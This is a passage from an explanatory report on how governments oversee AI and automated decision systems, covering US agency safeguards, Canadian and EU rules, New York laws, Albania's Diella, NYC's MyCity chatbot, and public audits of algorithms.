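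This argument is reasonable if the official redoes the work herself. It is much weaker if she has forty files to clear and agrees with the tool each time. Whether people in that position catch errors is an empirical question. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can summarise and recommend candidates, strongly influencing who gets the job, and still need no testing or monitoring under this guidance. OPM was responding to a real problem, though. In a blog post, *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, it complained that federal hiring takes 87 days on average and that agencies were reading the high-impact standard too cautiously.

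### The Chief AI Officer's two jobs

Chief AI Officers must both promote AI in their agencies and oversee compliance with the rules that restrain it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the policy describes them as "change agents and AI advocates" rather than overseers of bureaucracy. FedScoop found that at the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Chief AI Officer was also the chief information officer, who runs the department's technology.

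There is a case for combining the two jobs. Programme staff may hide projects from an officer whose only power is to say no, while someone who helps them build a system will learn about its defects early. Delay also has drawbacks, and the federal technologists whom Brookings interviewed described a risk-averse culture in which even good tools don't spread easily. The two jobs probably don't conflict most of the time, but they do when a system the officer has championed is about to miss a deadline and the officer must decide whether to insist on a safeguard, waive it or call the project a pilot.

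The Chief AI Officer can overrule a determination or revoke a waiver, and the system must then meet the full safeguards or shut down. But M-25-21 does not explicitly allow the officer to order a shutdown if the official running the programme objects. Such a dispute would presumably go to the agency head or the agency's AI governance board. In a large agency, the deputy head chairs that board and the Chief AI Officer is vice-chair.

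OMB sits above the agency head, and it can demand evidence of compliance and receives reports of waivers. Like the officers it supervises, OMB is also responsible for speeding up adoption. The memorandum sets no penalty for an agency that misses a deadline, and Vought writes in it that the policy "does not create rights or obligations for the public". A family that loses its benefits might have a claim under other laws, but it could not sue simply because the agency skipped the impact assessment.

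### What agencies reported in 2025 and 2026

Each agency must list its uses of AI once a year. The 2025 inventory contained 3,611 uses, and agencies classed 445 of them (12.3%) as high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds its figures from OMB's data file, confirms both numbers and shows that the 110 determinations are separate from the 445. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of the high-impact uses and the Department of Justice had 114. The Department of Health and Human Services listed the most uses of any agency, 447, but classed only two as high-impact.

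Brookings calculated that the number of AI uses agencies reported rose 69% from 2024 to 2025, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* put the rise at 105%. The higher figure is based on a 2024 total of 1,757, which seems to be an early count that later submissions raised to more than 2,100. Some of the growth came from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it included research projects it had previously left out.

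AI Analytics found that agencies had left the answers on each safeguard blank for about 71% of the 445 high-impact uses, and that only 16 uses had an established appeal process. These figures may overstate the problem, because OMB required answers only for systems in full operation, and many of the 445 were still in development or on trial. Brookings looked only at high-impact uses in operation and found that more than 85% lacked at least some of the required information. That is a poor result, although agencies may have done work they didn't report, or done poorly the work they did report.

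Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the safeguards or stop using the systems. Under the Biden administration's similar rules, agencies had received extensions of up to a year for 206 of the 227 uses then affecting rights or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the April 2026 deadline and checked their replies against their inventories.

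| Agency | Position around the April 2026 deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Answered the safeguard questions for 90 high-impact uses in operation; retired four others or returned them to development |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed its monitoring plan and independent review as unfinished |
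| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one high-impact use in operation did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had not published updated inventories |

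The deadline had some effect, since several agencies added information and a few withdrew systems. But some agencies complied by changing a system's label. That may be proper for a general office assistant such as Copilot, which is seldom the principal basis for a decision or action. The Environmental Protection Agency's remaining system is harder to defend, because M-25-21 required the agency to stop using it until the system met the requirements.

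ICE, the immigration enforcement agency within Homeland Security, began using an app called Mobile Fortify in May 2025 to identify people by their faces and fingerprints. In January 2026, ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment or set up a fail-safe or an appeal process, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Around the April deadline, the app was still in use and the department had published no update.

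The department's update finally appeared in July. It filled in most of the missing answers, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that officials had also used exemptions. ICE reclassified a licence-plate reader as a pilot, although the reader had been operating since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard entries. The border agency decided that an identity tool for travellers was not high-impact and deleted the entries it had completed. These changes may have been justified, but the border agency was required to publish a reason for the second one and did not.

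ICE also retired two high-impact systems, including the Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. ICE gave no public reason for ending it, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether the safeguards exposed a fault or the score had stopped being useful. The same problem applies to the roughly 9% of uses that agencies had marked as retired in the 2025 inventory, so it would be wrong to count them as systems that oversight had shut down.

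### Canada sends the riskiest systems to ministers

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, is also an internal government policy, but it covers more kinds of software, including programs that follow fixed rules. It applies to technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision. In Canada, a system like Australia's Robodebt would need an assessment before launch.

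The senior official in charge of the programme, usually an assistant deputy minister, must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels based on how seriously and permanently its decisions could affect people. Systems at level two and above need expert peer review. At levels three and four, a person must make the final decision. The department's top civil servant must approve a level three system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, must approve a level four system.

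The US memorandum delegates risk acceptance to lower levels of the organisation, while Canada's directive requires approval from more senior people as the possible harm increases. Canada's approach makes it harder for senior people to claim they didn't know about a system, but it is slower, and ministers may know little about the model they are approving. Scott Morrison took Robodebt to cabinet, for example, and that did not expose the error.

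The official in charge of a Canadian programme or the head of the department can stop the programme's system. The Treasury Board's staff monitor compliance, and the Board can refuse to approve a level four system. But departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, so answers that understate a system's risks could keep it below the level at which ministers would see it. The main people checking compliance also work for the same government that wants to use the software. Like M-25-21, the directive excludes national security systems.

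### The EU adds an outside regulator

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems between suppliers and deployers. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can ignore or reverse its output and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. A caseworker allowed to overrule a score would have little real authority if her manager punished her for doing so.

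The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects of most high-risk systems on fundamental rights before first using them, and to notify the regulator of the results. The assessment must cover who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong.

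Several parties can therefore stop a system. The staff member overseeing it can interrupt it, the agency must suspend it if it appears dangerous, and the regulator can order the agency or supplier to fix or withdraw it. The regulator is the important difference from the US and Canadian rules, because it is outside the agency and enforces a law the agency cannot waive for itself.

The Act also allows exemptions. A supplier can decide that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk because, for instance, it only does preparatory work and does not materially influence decisions. This resembles a US determination, except that the supplier makes it. A listed system that profiles individuals can never be exempted this way, so a model that scores benefit claimants would be unlikely to qualify. The Act also excludes military, defence and national security uses, and lets each member state decide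 how far regulators can fine public bodies.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits, policing and migration. If a public authority's system is on the market before then and its design does not change significantly, the authority and the supplier have until August 2, 2030 to comply. In the meantime, a European family wrongly flagged for fraud will have to rely mainly on data protection law and the courts, as the Dutch parents did.

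## What can elected officials control?

The officials who approve AI systems and exempt them from safeguards ultimately work for elected officials, whom voters can remove. Elected officials can pass a law that permits or bans a use of AI, refuse to fund it, question or dismiss the people who run it, or order the system shut down.

How well these tools work depends partly on the form of government. In a parliamentary system, such as Australia's or the Netherlands', the government stays in office only while parliament supports it. In a presidential system, voters elect the chief executive separately, and the legislature cannot remove that person merely for running a department badly. US states and many US cities work this way, with a governor or mayor as chief executive.

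### Laws and budgets

A law binds an agency more firmly than an internal policy such as M-25-21, because the agency's officials cannot waive it unless the law lets them. A parliamentary government usually leads the legislative majority, so parliament rarely bans an AI system the government wants to keep. In a presidential system, a hostile legislature can pass a ban, but the president can usually veto it.

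Several members of the US Congress have introduced a bill to repeal the authorisation for a federal AI pilot in six states. The pilot has slowed and denied medical care for older people, according to *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government* (2026), a newsletter from the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes the Trump administration. To become law, the bill would need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

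Legislatures can also withhold funding. In a parliamentary system, a government that loses a vote on its budget may fall, so its own members seldom rebel over one piece of software. The US Congress can forbid spending on a particular use without causing the government to fall, though the president can veto that too. Legislators would first have to find the system in the accounts. New York City spent more than US$100 million on MyCity, an online portal for city services, through over 120 agreements with about 50 suppliers, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025). The portal's chatbot, which was later widely criticized, accounted for perhaps US$500,000 of that.

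### New York State's LOADinG Act

New York State passed one of the more ambitious US laws on government automation in 2024, then repealed its main safeguards twice before they took effect. The New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023), or LOADinG Act, barred state agencies from using automated systems without "continued and operational meaningful human review" in decisions about public benefits or other decisions that materially affect people's rights or safety. The reviewer had to understand the system's limitations and have the authority to change its decisions.

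Agencies also had to test each system for accuracy and bias at least every two years, and again before any material change. They had to send the assessment to the governor and the leaders of both legislative houses at least 30 days before launch. If the assessment showed discriminatory outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system. The act's definition covered software that follows predefined rules, so the act could have applied to a system like MiDAS, which M-25-21 would not have covered.

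Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2024, and these rules were due to start a year later. But in February 2025 she signed an amendment that removed the human review and the impact assessments. It instead required the state to keep an inventory of its AI systems and agencies to list the automated tools they used in employment decisions, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. In December 2025 Hochul signed an expansion that restored the assessments and some human review and extended them to local government, but she signed a repeal of these requirements two months later.

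Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* explains how this happened. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to pass a second one changing it, and they negotiate the terms in private. Hochul has done this with about one bill in seven. In the memorandum for the first amending bill, the sponsor called some of the original rules unnecessarily burdensome, but the public record doesn't show who objected to what. The power to veto gives a governor this leverage even if she doesn't use it. In a parliamentary system, ministers would more often argue over the terms before introducing a bill.

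The act's job protections, which survived both rounds, bar agencies from using AI to displace employees or take over their current duties. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026) extended these protections to counties, cities, towns and villages, with an expiry date of July 2028. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that an accountability law has become a job-protection law that will deny the public better services. The teachers' union NYSUT (2025) saw the two aims as connected, because keeping public employees in their roles would prevent AI from becoming the "sole decision maker" for vital services.

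The union has a point about the off-switch, since an agency that keeps its caseworkers has people who can do the work if it stops the AI. But the act no longer requires those caseworkers to review the AI's decisions.

### Hearings, dismissals and ministerial responsibility

In parliamentary systems, ministers regularly answer questions from members of parliament, but the government's supporters often hold a majority on the committees that investigate it. In the US, congressional committees question agency heads rather than the president, and can subpoena documents and testimony.

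Committees can only ask about the AI uses they know of, and public inventories can be incomplete. The Revolving Door Project reports that the FBI's public inventory listed 50 uses of AI, but the bureau's Chief AI Officer told a conference that it had 139. Some of the unlisted uses may have been exempt from publication.

In parliamentary systems, ministers generally have to answer to parliament for everything their departments do, including decisions they never saw. This duty, called ministerial responsibility, does not require a minister to resign over every mistake. After a British minister resigned in 1954 over his officials' mishandling of farmland at Crichel Down, the home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, explained what it requires. Ministers must defend officials who followed their orders or policy. They need not defend actions they neither knew about nor approve of, but they must still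 tell parliament what happened and put it right.

In the benefits example, the minister could hardly deny responsibility for the threshold of 80 if the programme manager had chosen it because of her savings target.

A US cabinet secretary answers mainly to the president, who can dismiss her. The Senate can reject a nominee, but once she is in office Congress can remove her only by impeachment, and the Senate has never convicted a cabinet secretary. A parliament can bring down a whole government with a vote of no confidence. But the government's own parties usually hold the majority, so it is rare for a government to fall over its treatment of citizens, as the Dutch cabinet did in 2021.

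### Diella, Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella had previously been a chatbot on the government's online services portal. But Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the president's decree did not list Diella as a minister, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The decree made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". A month later DW found no evidence that the system was making any decisions.

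Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* reported that the opposition leader Sali Berisha asked parliament, "Who will control Diella?" Thirty-nine opposition members then asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that dealt with the virtual minister. A majority of the court rejected the request on October 8, 2026. In its notice, published in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), the court said that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is accountable for them.

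The court published its reasons in November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court held that Diella is a program with no legal capacity, which officials use to process data in public procurement, and is neither a minister nor a ministry. The rules on who may become a minister therefore did not apply to Diella. The majority also relied on narrower grounds, including that the decrees affected only the prime minister and so were not general rules the court could review. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

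The opposition lost the case but got an answer to Berisha's question. Rama is accountable for Diella. Because the program has no powers of its own, any contract award would still be the legal act of the official or body with the power to make it.

Getting Rama to give an account is harder because his Socialist Party, which has won four elections in a row, controls the parliament that would have to question him. A commentary in European Western Balkans (2025) objected that the appointment had no constitutional basis and that no independent watchdog could examine how the system worked.

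Prosecutors have been more active, investigating the government agency that built Diella over allegations that its managers steered contracts to favoured companies. The agency's director and her deputy were under house arrest by mid-2026, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up...*. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the investigation was still open on the virtual minister's first anniversary. The allegations concern people rigging tenders, the problem Rama had promised Diella would solve.

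### New York City's chatbot and the mayor's order

A chief executive can often order the government to stop using an AI system without any new law. In a presidential government, departments generally have to obey such an order from the president, governor or mayor. In a parliamentary government, the order would usually come from the minister in charge, and a prime minister who disagreed might have to persuade or replace that minister. None of them could lawfully stop an AI system that a statute required the government to use.

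New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to explain city rules to business owners. In March 2024 the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported that the chatbot was giving illegal advice. It told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, for example, and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who used housing vouchers. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it. The city added disclaimers and improved some answers, and in March 2025 it expanded the chatbot to cover city services in general.

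The Comptroller's auditors still found inconsistencies in the chatbot's answers in 2025. That July and August, 50 of the 70 people who rated its answers were dissatisfied. However, users had asked more than 2,200 questions, and dissatisfied users may have been more likely to leave a rating. The city claimed the chatbot was over 95% accurate, but when the auditors counted every question users had asked, they calculated between 84.8% and 92.7% for August.

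Zohran Mamdani won the mayoral election in November 2025. A member of his transition team had read the news reports about the chatbot and suggested cutting it as a possible saving. In late January 2026, while discussing how to close a US$12 billion budget gap, Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

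The order took about a week to carry out, but it came 22 months after the first reports. Adams could have given the same order at any time. He had publicly defended the chatbot, and Mamdani had no reason to. Voters can hardly be said to have punished Adams for it, since he dropped out of the race before election day and the chatbot was a tiny part of the city's business. The chatbot was also easier to stop than a benefits system would be, because the city could send people to its ordinary website.

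### Authority without much information

Because voters can replace them, elected officials have a claim to control government AI that auditors and engineers lack. They can also reopen a question that a technical system appears to have settled. The AI researcher and philosopher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, whom Arab News quoted on Diella, worries that a machine offering the "right" answer will prevent deliberation. He argues that politicians take responsibility for their choices, whereas people may feel unable to go against a machine they assume is perfect.

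The case against relying on elected officials is that they usually know little about the system and review it too late. Santoro imagines a city that buys one platform to manage traffic, energy, policing and budgets, and later lets it set its own intermediate goals. Investment gradually shifts towards neighbourhoods that already perform well. Police patrols concentrate where recorded incidents are high, which produces more recorded incidents. The software is pursuing the goals the city gave it, but when residents complain, no official can fully explain how it made the trade-offs.

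Procurement can set priorities early in more ordinary cases too. In The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active despite widespread evidence* (2024), an executive at a company that worked on New York's chatbot recalled that the city's question in every conversation was "How do we get to yes?" He acknowledged concerns but said they were something to work through, not a reason to slow down. By the time the errors became public, the mayor had a flagship project to defend. Robodebt's ministers also defended their project, attacking critics when the press exposed it.

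Santoro proposes making the political decisions in advance. Legislatures would set prohibitions, rights to a fair process and transparency rules. Agencies would turn these into limits for each system, such as automatic pauses when results fall outside an expected range. Suppliers would have to show how they meet the limits before winning a contract.

Legislators could also vote on a system before an agency deploys it. San Francisco has required this for surveillance technology since 2019, when its legislature, the Board of Supervisors, also banned city departments from using facial recognition. In 2024 voters loosened the rule, allowing the police to start using a new tool and submit a policy for it within a year. The original LOADinG Act did not require a vote, but it would have given legislators 30 days' notice and a chance to object.

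A single vote to approve a system would not cover later changes to it. New York City's chatbot began by answering questions about business rules and later covered city services generally, so a council that had approved the first version would have needed to vote again. Legislators might also approve systems they don't understand, which is why some reformers want legislatures to have their own technical staff. Such staff can tell a committee what to ask but cannot make its members act on the answers. The US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment for this purpose in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995.

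### Do voters blame politicians less when an algorithm is involved?

Some critics fear that politicians will adopt AI partly so that they can blame it. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, blamed an algorithm in August 2020, after the exam regulator used a statistical model to set grades for cancelled exams in England. The model lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. The government abandoned the model's grades four days after publishing them, and Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. The head of the regulator resigned and the government removed the education department's top civil servant, but the education secretary kept his job for another year.

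Experiments give mixed evidence on whether this kind of excuse works. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two survey experiments on three representative US samples, asking people to evaluate a court decision made after the judge received advice from an algorithm. Following the advice did not protect the judge from blame, and ignoring it did not generally increase the blame. The effect of advice from an algorithm did not differ significantly from that of advice from other sources. Respondents blamed the judge more when they thought he was using the algorithm to abdicate his responsibility.

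Private companies may face less blame. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they did not think the algorithm had a prejudiced motive.

Unlike those two sets of experiments, an earlier one involved elected politicians, though not AI. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (2016), James, Jilke and colleagues asked 1,000 people about badly maintained streets in England and varied what they were told about who ran the service. People blamed local politicians less when a unit inside the government managed the work than when the politicians managed it themselves. Hiring a private company did not reduce the blame.

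These results suggest that the officials who run a system may protect a politician from blame more than the software or its supplier does, which is roughly what happened after the exam results in 2020. The results do not establish that AI lets politicians avoid blame.

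## What can independent auditors establish?

Elected officials rarely have the time or expertise to examine an AI system, and the agency running it has reasons to describe it favourably. Independent auditors can read the contract, check the data and test the results, then tell parliament how often the system is wrong and whether anyone in the agency is monitoring it. In most countries, auditors cannot order the agency to act on their findings.

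### How auditors examine a system

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its framework, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), lists 31 practices for auditors to look for, grouped under governance, data, performance and monitoring, and suggests questions to ask and evidence to collect for each. INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* explains that the audit offices of Norway, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK wrote a similar guide because public auditors had little guidance on auditing machine learning. According to the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Germany's audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, the guide draws on pilot audits and includes a catalogue for auditors to work from.

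Auditors using these guides on the benefits agency's fraud model would first decide how much to examine. An audit of the model alone would miss the threshold of 80 and the caseworker with forty files to clear, so they should follow a claim from the data feed to the letter announcing the suspension. They also need criteria for judging the system, such as the law, the contract and the agency's own goals. If the agency never decided how many wrongful suspensions it would tolerate, the auditors would have little to measure against.

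The auditors would then collect documents, including the contract, the test results and the log of changes to the model. Experts at a GAO forum thought agencies should also give outside assessors a copy of the model or its code. Interviews matter too, because developers often focus on scoring well on one technical measure and neglect legality, transparency and fairness. *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, from the UK's National Audit Office, includes this in its summary of the risks the European offices identified.

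To check the data, the auditors would take a random sample of claims and compare the feed with payslips, which should expose the double-counted job. To check the model, they would run it on past claims whose correct outcome they know. They could also change one detail at a time, such as nationality, and see whether the score moves. They can do all this without understanding the model's inner workings, but GAO cautions that opacity makes errors harder to detect, whether the software is complex or the supplier keeps it secret.

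Auditors would also test the agency's controls, which are its measures for preventing and catching mistakes. They would check who can change the threshold, whether the software records each change, and how often caseworkers overrule a score. If caseworkers suspend the payment almost every time the model flags a claim, including claims that turn out to be honest, their review adds little. GAO expects agencies to decide in advance how far a model's data and results may drift before someone intervenes.

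The auditors would normally send the agency a draft, publish their report with the agency's response, and later check which recommendations it has carried out.

### What error rates can show

Suppose 5,000 people from group A and 5,000 from group B claim a benefit, and 50 claims in each group are wrongful. A fraud model catches 40 of the 50 in each group. It also wrongly flags 2% of the honest claimants in group A and 8% of those in group B.

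| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 4,950 | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| Wrongful claims caught | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80 of 100 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 99 (2%) | 396 (8%) | 495 (5%) |
| Total flags | 139 | 436 | 575 |
| Share of flags that are right | 29% | 9% | 14% |

The supplier could truthfully advertise this model as 95% accurate, because it classifies 9,485 of the 10,000 claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate. The overall figure doesn't show that six out of seven flags are wrong, or that the model flags honest members of group B four times as often as honest members of group A. Those two facts matter far more to claimants than overall accuracy does.

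Whether the model treats the groups equally depends on the measure. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes three common ones, using medical patients as an example. Equal sensitivity requires a model to catch the same share of true cases in each group. This model catches 80% in both, so an agency that reported only sensitivity could present it as perfectly fair. Equalized odds also requires the model to clear the same share of the people who should be cleared in each group, which it doesn't do. Predictive parity requires the same share of flags to be correct in each group. The model fails this test too, because 29% of its flags are correct in group A and 9% in group B.

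Both groups in the example have the same rate of wrongful claims, so there is no mathematical reason for the model to treat them differently. If the rates differed, no useful model that sometimes flagged honest people could satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. Someone would have to choose between the two, which is a political decision and not one for an auditor to make.

The agency's files would not contain all these figures. If it investigates every flagged claim, it can learn that 495 of them were honest. But it does not investigate the other 9,425 claims, so it cannot know that the model missed 20 wrongful ones. Auditors could investigate a random sample of unflagged claims, but only about one in 470 is wrongful, so a sample of 500 would probably include no more than two. Small samples also make differences between groups uncertain. Among 100 honest claimants from each group,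 the auditors should expect the model to flag about two in group A and eight in group B, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

Auditors need detailed records, which agencies are often reluctant to release. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting healthcare coverage, and compared how well auditors could use different kinds of data to measure differences between groups. Anonymising individual records or removing details to protect privacy could make the estimates unreliable. Some agencies hold no data on ethnicity, so someone would have to collect it or estimate it from other data before calculating error rates by ethnic group.

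Even a solid finding that the model flags one group four times as often as another does not explain the difference. Members of group B might, for example, hold more short-term jobs, which the data feed records badly. The auditors could test that explanation, but a court would have to decide whether the result was unlawful discrimination.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) began auditing government algorithms in 2021. The government had no basic requirements of its own, so the court drew up a list and applied it to nine algorithms. Its *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reported that three of the nine met all the requirements.

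| Organisation | What its algorithm did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helped decide whether people were medically fit to drive | Met the requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matched traffic fines to number plates | Met the requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sent municipalities signals for checking welfare payments | Met the requirements |
| Benefits department of the tax authority | Assessed applications for housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
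| Enterprise agency | Scored businesses' applications for pandemic support | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assessed state pension applications | Weak IT controls |
| Identity data office | Checked the quality of passport photographs | Several failures; could not verify for itself that the algorithm worked properly |
| Migration directorate | Searched for foreigners who had already registered | Several failures; outsourced the work without agreeing who was responsible for what |
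| Police | Forecast where and when crime was likely | Several failures; did not check for bias |

The auditors picked systems that had a large effect on people and that they suspected had problems. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full Dutch report, therefore warns against generalising from the six failures to the whole government. The audit questions covered governance, the model and its data, privacy and IT management, with ethical principles built into each area.

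Many of the faults were ordinary administrative ones. For example, six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Technical complexity was a poor guide to risk. Both of the complex systems, the photograph checker and the police forecasts, failed on several counts, but so did the migration directorate's fairly simple search tool. Four of the nine systems could make decisions automatically, including the enterprise agency's model, which approved low-risk applications by itself and sent the rest to an official. None of these four was technically complex.

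The police system, CAS, shows the difference between auditing an agency's controls and auditing its results. The auditors found that the police were not checking CAS properly for bias, but they did not find that CAS was biased. In answers that the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, published in 2022, the justice minister explained that the auditors could not tell whether CAS discriminated without looking deeper into the algorithm themselves. A reader who saw only that the police had failed the audit might assume that the auditors had found bias in the system.

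In a further reply (Tweede Kamer, 2022), the minister also objected that the auditors had marked the police down under the EU's general data protection law, although a separate Dutch law governs police data. She said nobody could predict what the result would have been under that law. Her objection shows how an agency can contest an audit if the auditors choose the wrong standard, but it does not answer the finding about bias checks.

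### What happened after the audit

The minister for digital affairs promised immediate action on the audit. The police and the migration service were less receptive, and the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called their response "particularly worrying". The auditors could ask the responsible minister to intervene, but they could not suspend CAS.

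In February 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the police had quietly abandoned CAS after about ten years. The justice minister explained why in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026). About 18 months earlier, the police had begun tightening their own quality checks on algorithms. They concluded that CAS no longer met current standards and that fixing it would cost more than it was worth. CAS had stayed in use for more than two years after the audit. The minister did not mention the audit, so it is hard to know how much the auditors contributed to the decision. They may have made the police take quality checks more seriously without directly causing the shutdown.

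Auditors also have reason to be careful about recommending a shutdown. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets, which people use to pay for their own care. The Netherlands Court of Audit pointed out that after such a change civil servants do more work by hand and receive fewer warnings of possible misuse.

A later audit looked at iTrechter, which the police use to search number-plate camera data for patterns that may indicate crime. An officer decides whether to follow up each hit. For *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, published in May 2026, the Algemene Rekenkamer checked 48 possible risks in how a motorway patrol team uses the system. The police managed most of them fully or partly. For example, a prosecutor had to approve each search profile, and no profile could run for more than a year.

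But the police did not record what the team's hits led to, so nobody could calculate how many hits officers followed up, how many of those produced a useful result, or a figure equivalent to the 14% in the benefits example. The police had also never carried out the legally required privacy impact assessment. When members of parliament asked for more detail, the auditors answered in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion puts one group at a disadvantage. For about half the profiles examined, they had not explicitly justified why they needed the personal data.

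This is roughly how an audit office is supposed to help elected officials. The committee could ask about indirect discrimination in such detail only because the auditors had first examined the profiles. Whether the police change anything is now up to them, the minister and parliament.

### How much can an audit office cover?

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines three algorithms a year in its annual audit, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). For the court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 public organisations reported 433 AI systems, of which they had retired 141. At three a year, auditing the other 292 would take almost a century. The auditors can concentrate on the riskiest systems once they know which those are.

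What independent auditors can establish depends partly on the government. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations surveyed did not know whether the system was meeting expectations. They had entered only 5% of all their systems in the public algorithm register. The auditors warned that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The survey also relied on ministries assessing themselves at short notice, as the government noted when the Tweede Kamer asked why text-recognition software was missing from it.

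US auditors have the same difficulty. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that 11 agencies reported a total of 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. GAO took these numbers from the agencies' own inventories. It looked for duplicates and missing entries and judged the data reliable enough for a general overview, which seems fair. But these checks might not reveal a system that an agency had left out altogether, and the Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory.

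Expertise also limits what auditors can establish. The NAO reported that its auditors came across few machine-learning models in public decision-making, though it expected to see more. Auditors who rarely see such models get little practice at testing them. Chatbots and other generative systems are even harder to test, because the same question can produce different answers and there may be no single correct one. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing AI algorithms*, a 2025 article, identifies a gap in existing audit methods and proposes a framework for public auditors that covers a system's whole life.

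### Recent audits in the United States and Australia

Many audits examine how an organisation manages AI rather than testing particular models. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examines whether the US Defense Department is following its own policy on responsible AI. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and GAO looked at some of them, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. Since 2022, a central office led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer has guided this work, while the military services and defence agencies carry it out.

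GAO found that the central office had trouble working with the rest of the department and lacked some of the staff it needed. It recommended that the office define roles in the forum where officials are supposed to resolve problems, decide how often the forum should meet, and address the staffing needs. These proposals are modest for a department that wants to adopt AI much faster, but unclear responsibility leads to the problem of many hands. A member of Congress could not learn from the findings how often the target-recognition software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one.

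GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out recommendations from GAO's earlier AI reports. The central office had meanwhile moved down the hierarchy. Since August 2025, its head has reported to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary of defense.

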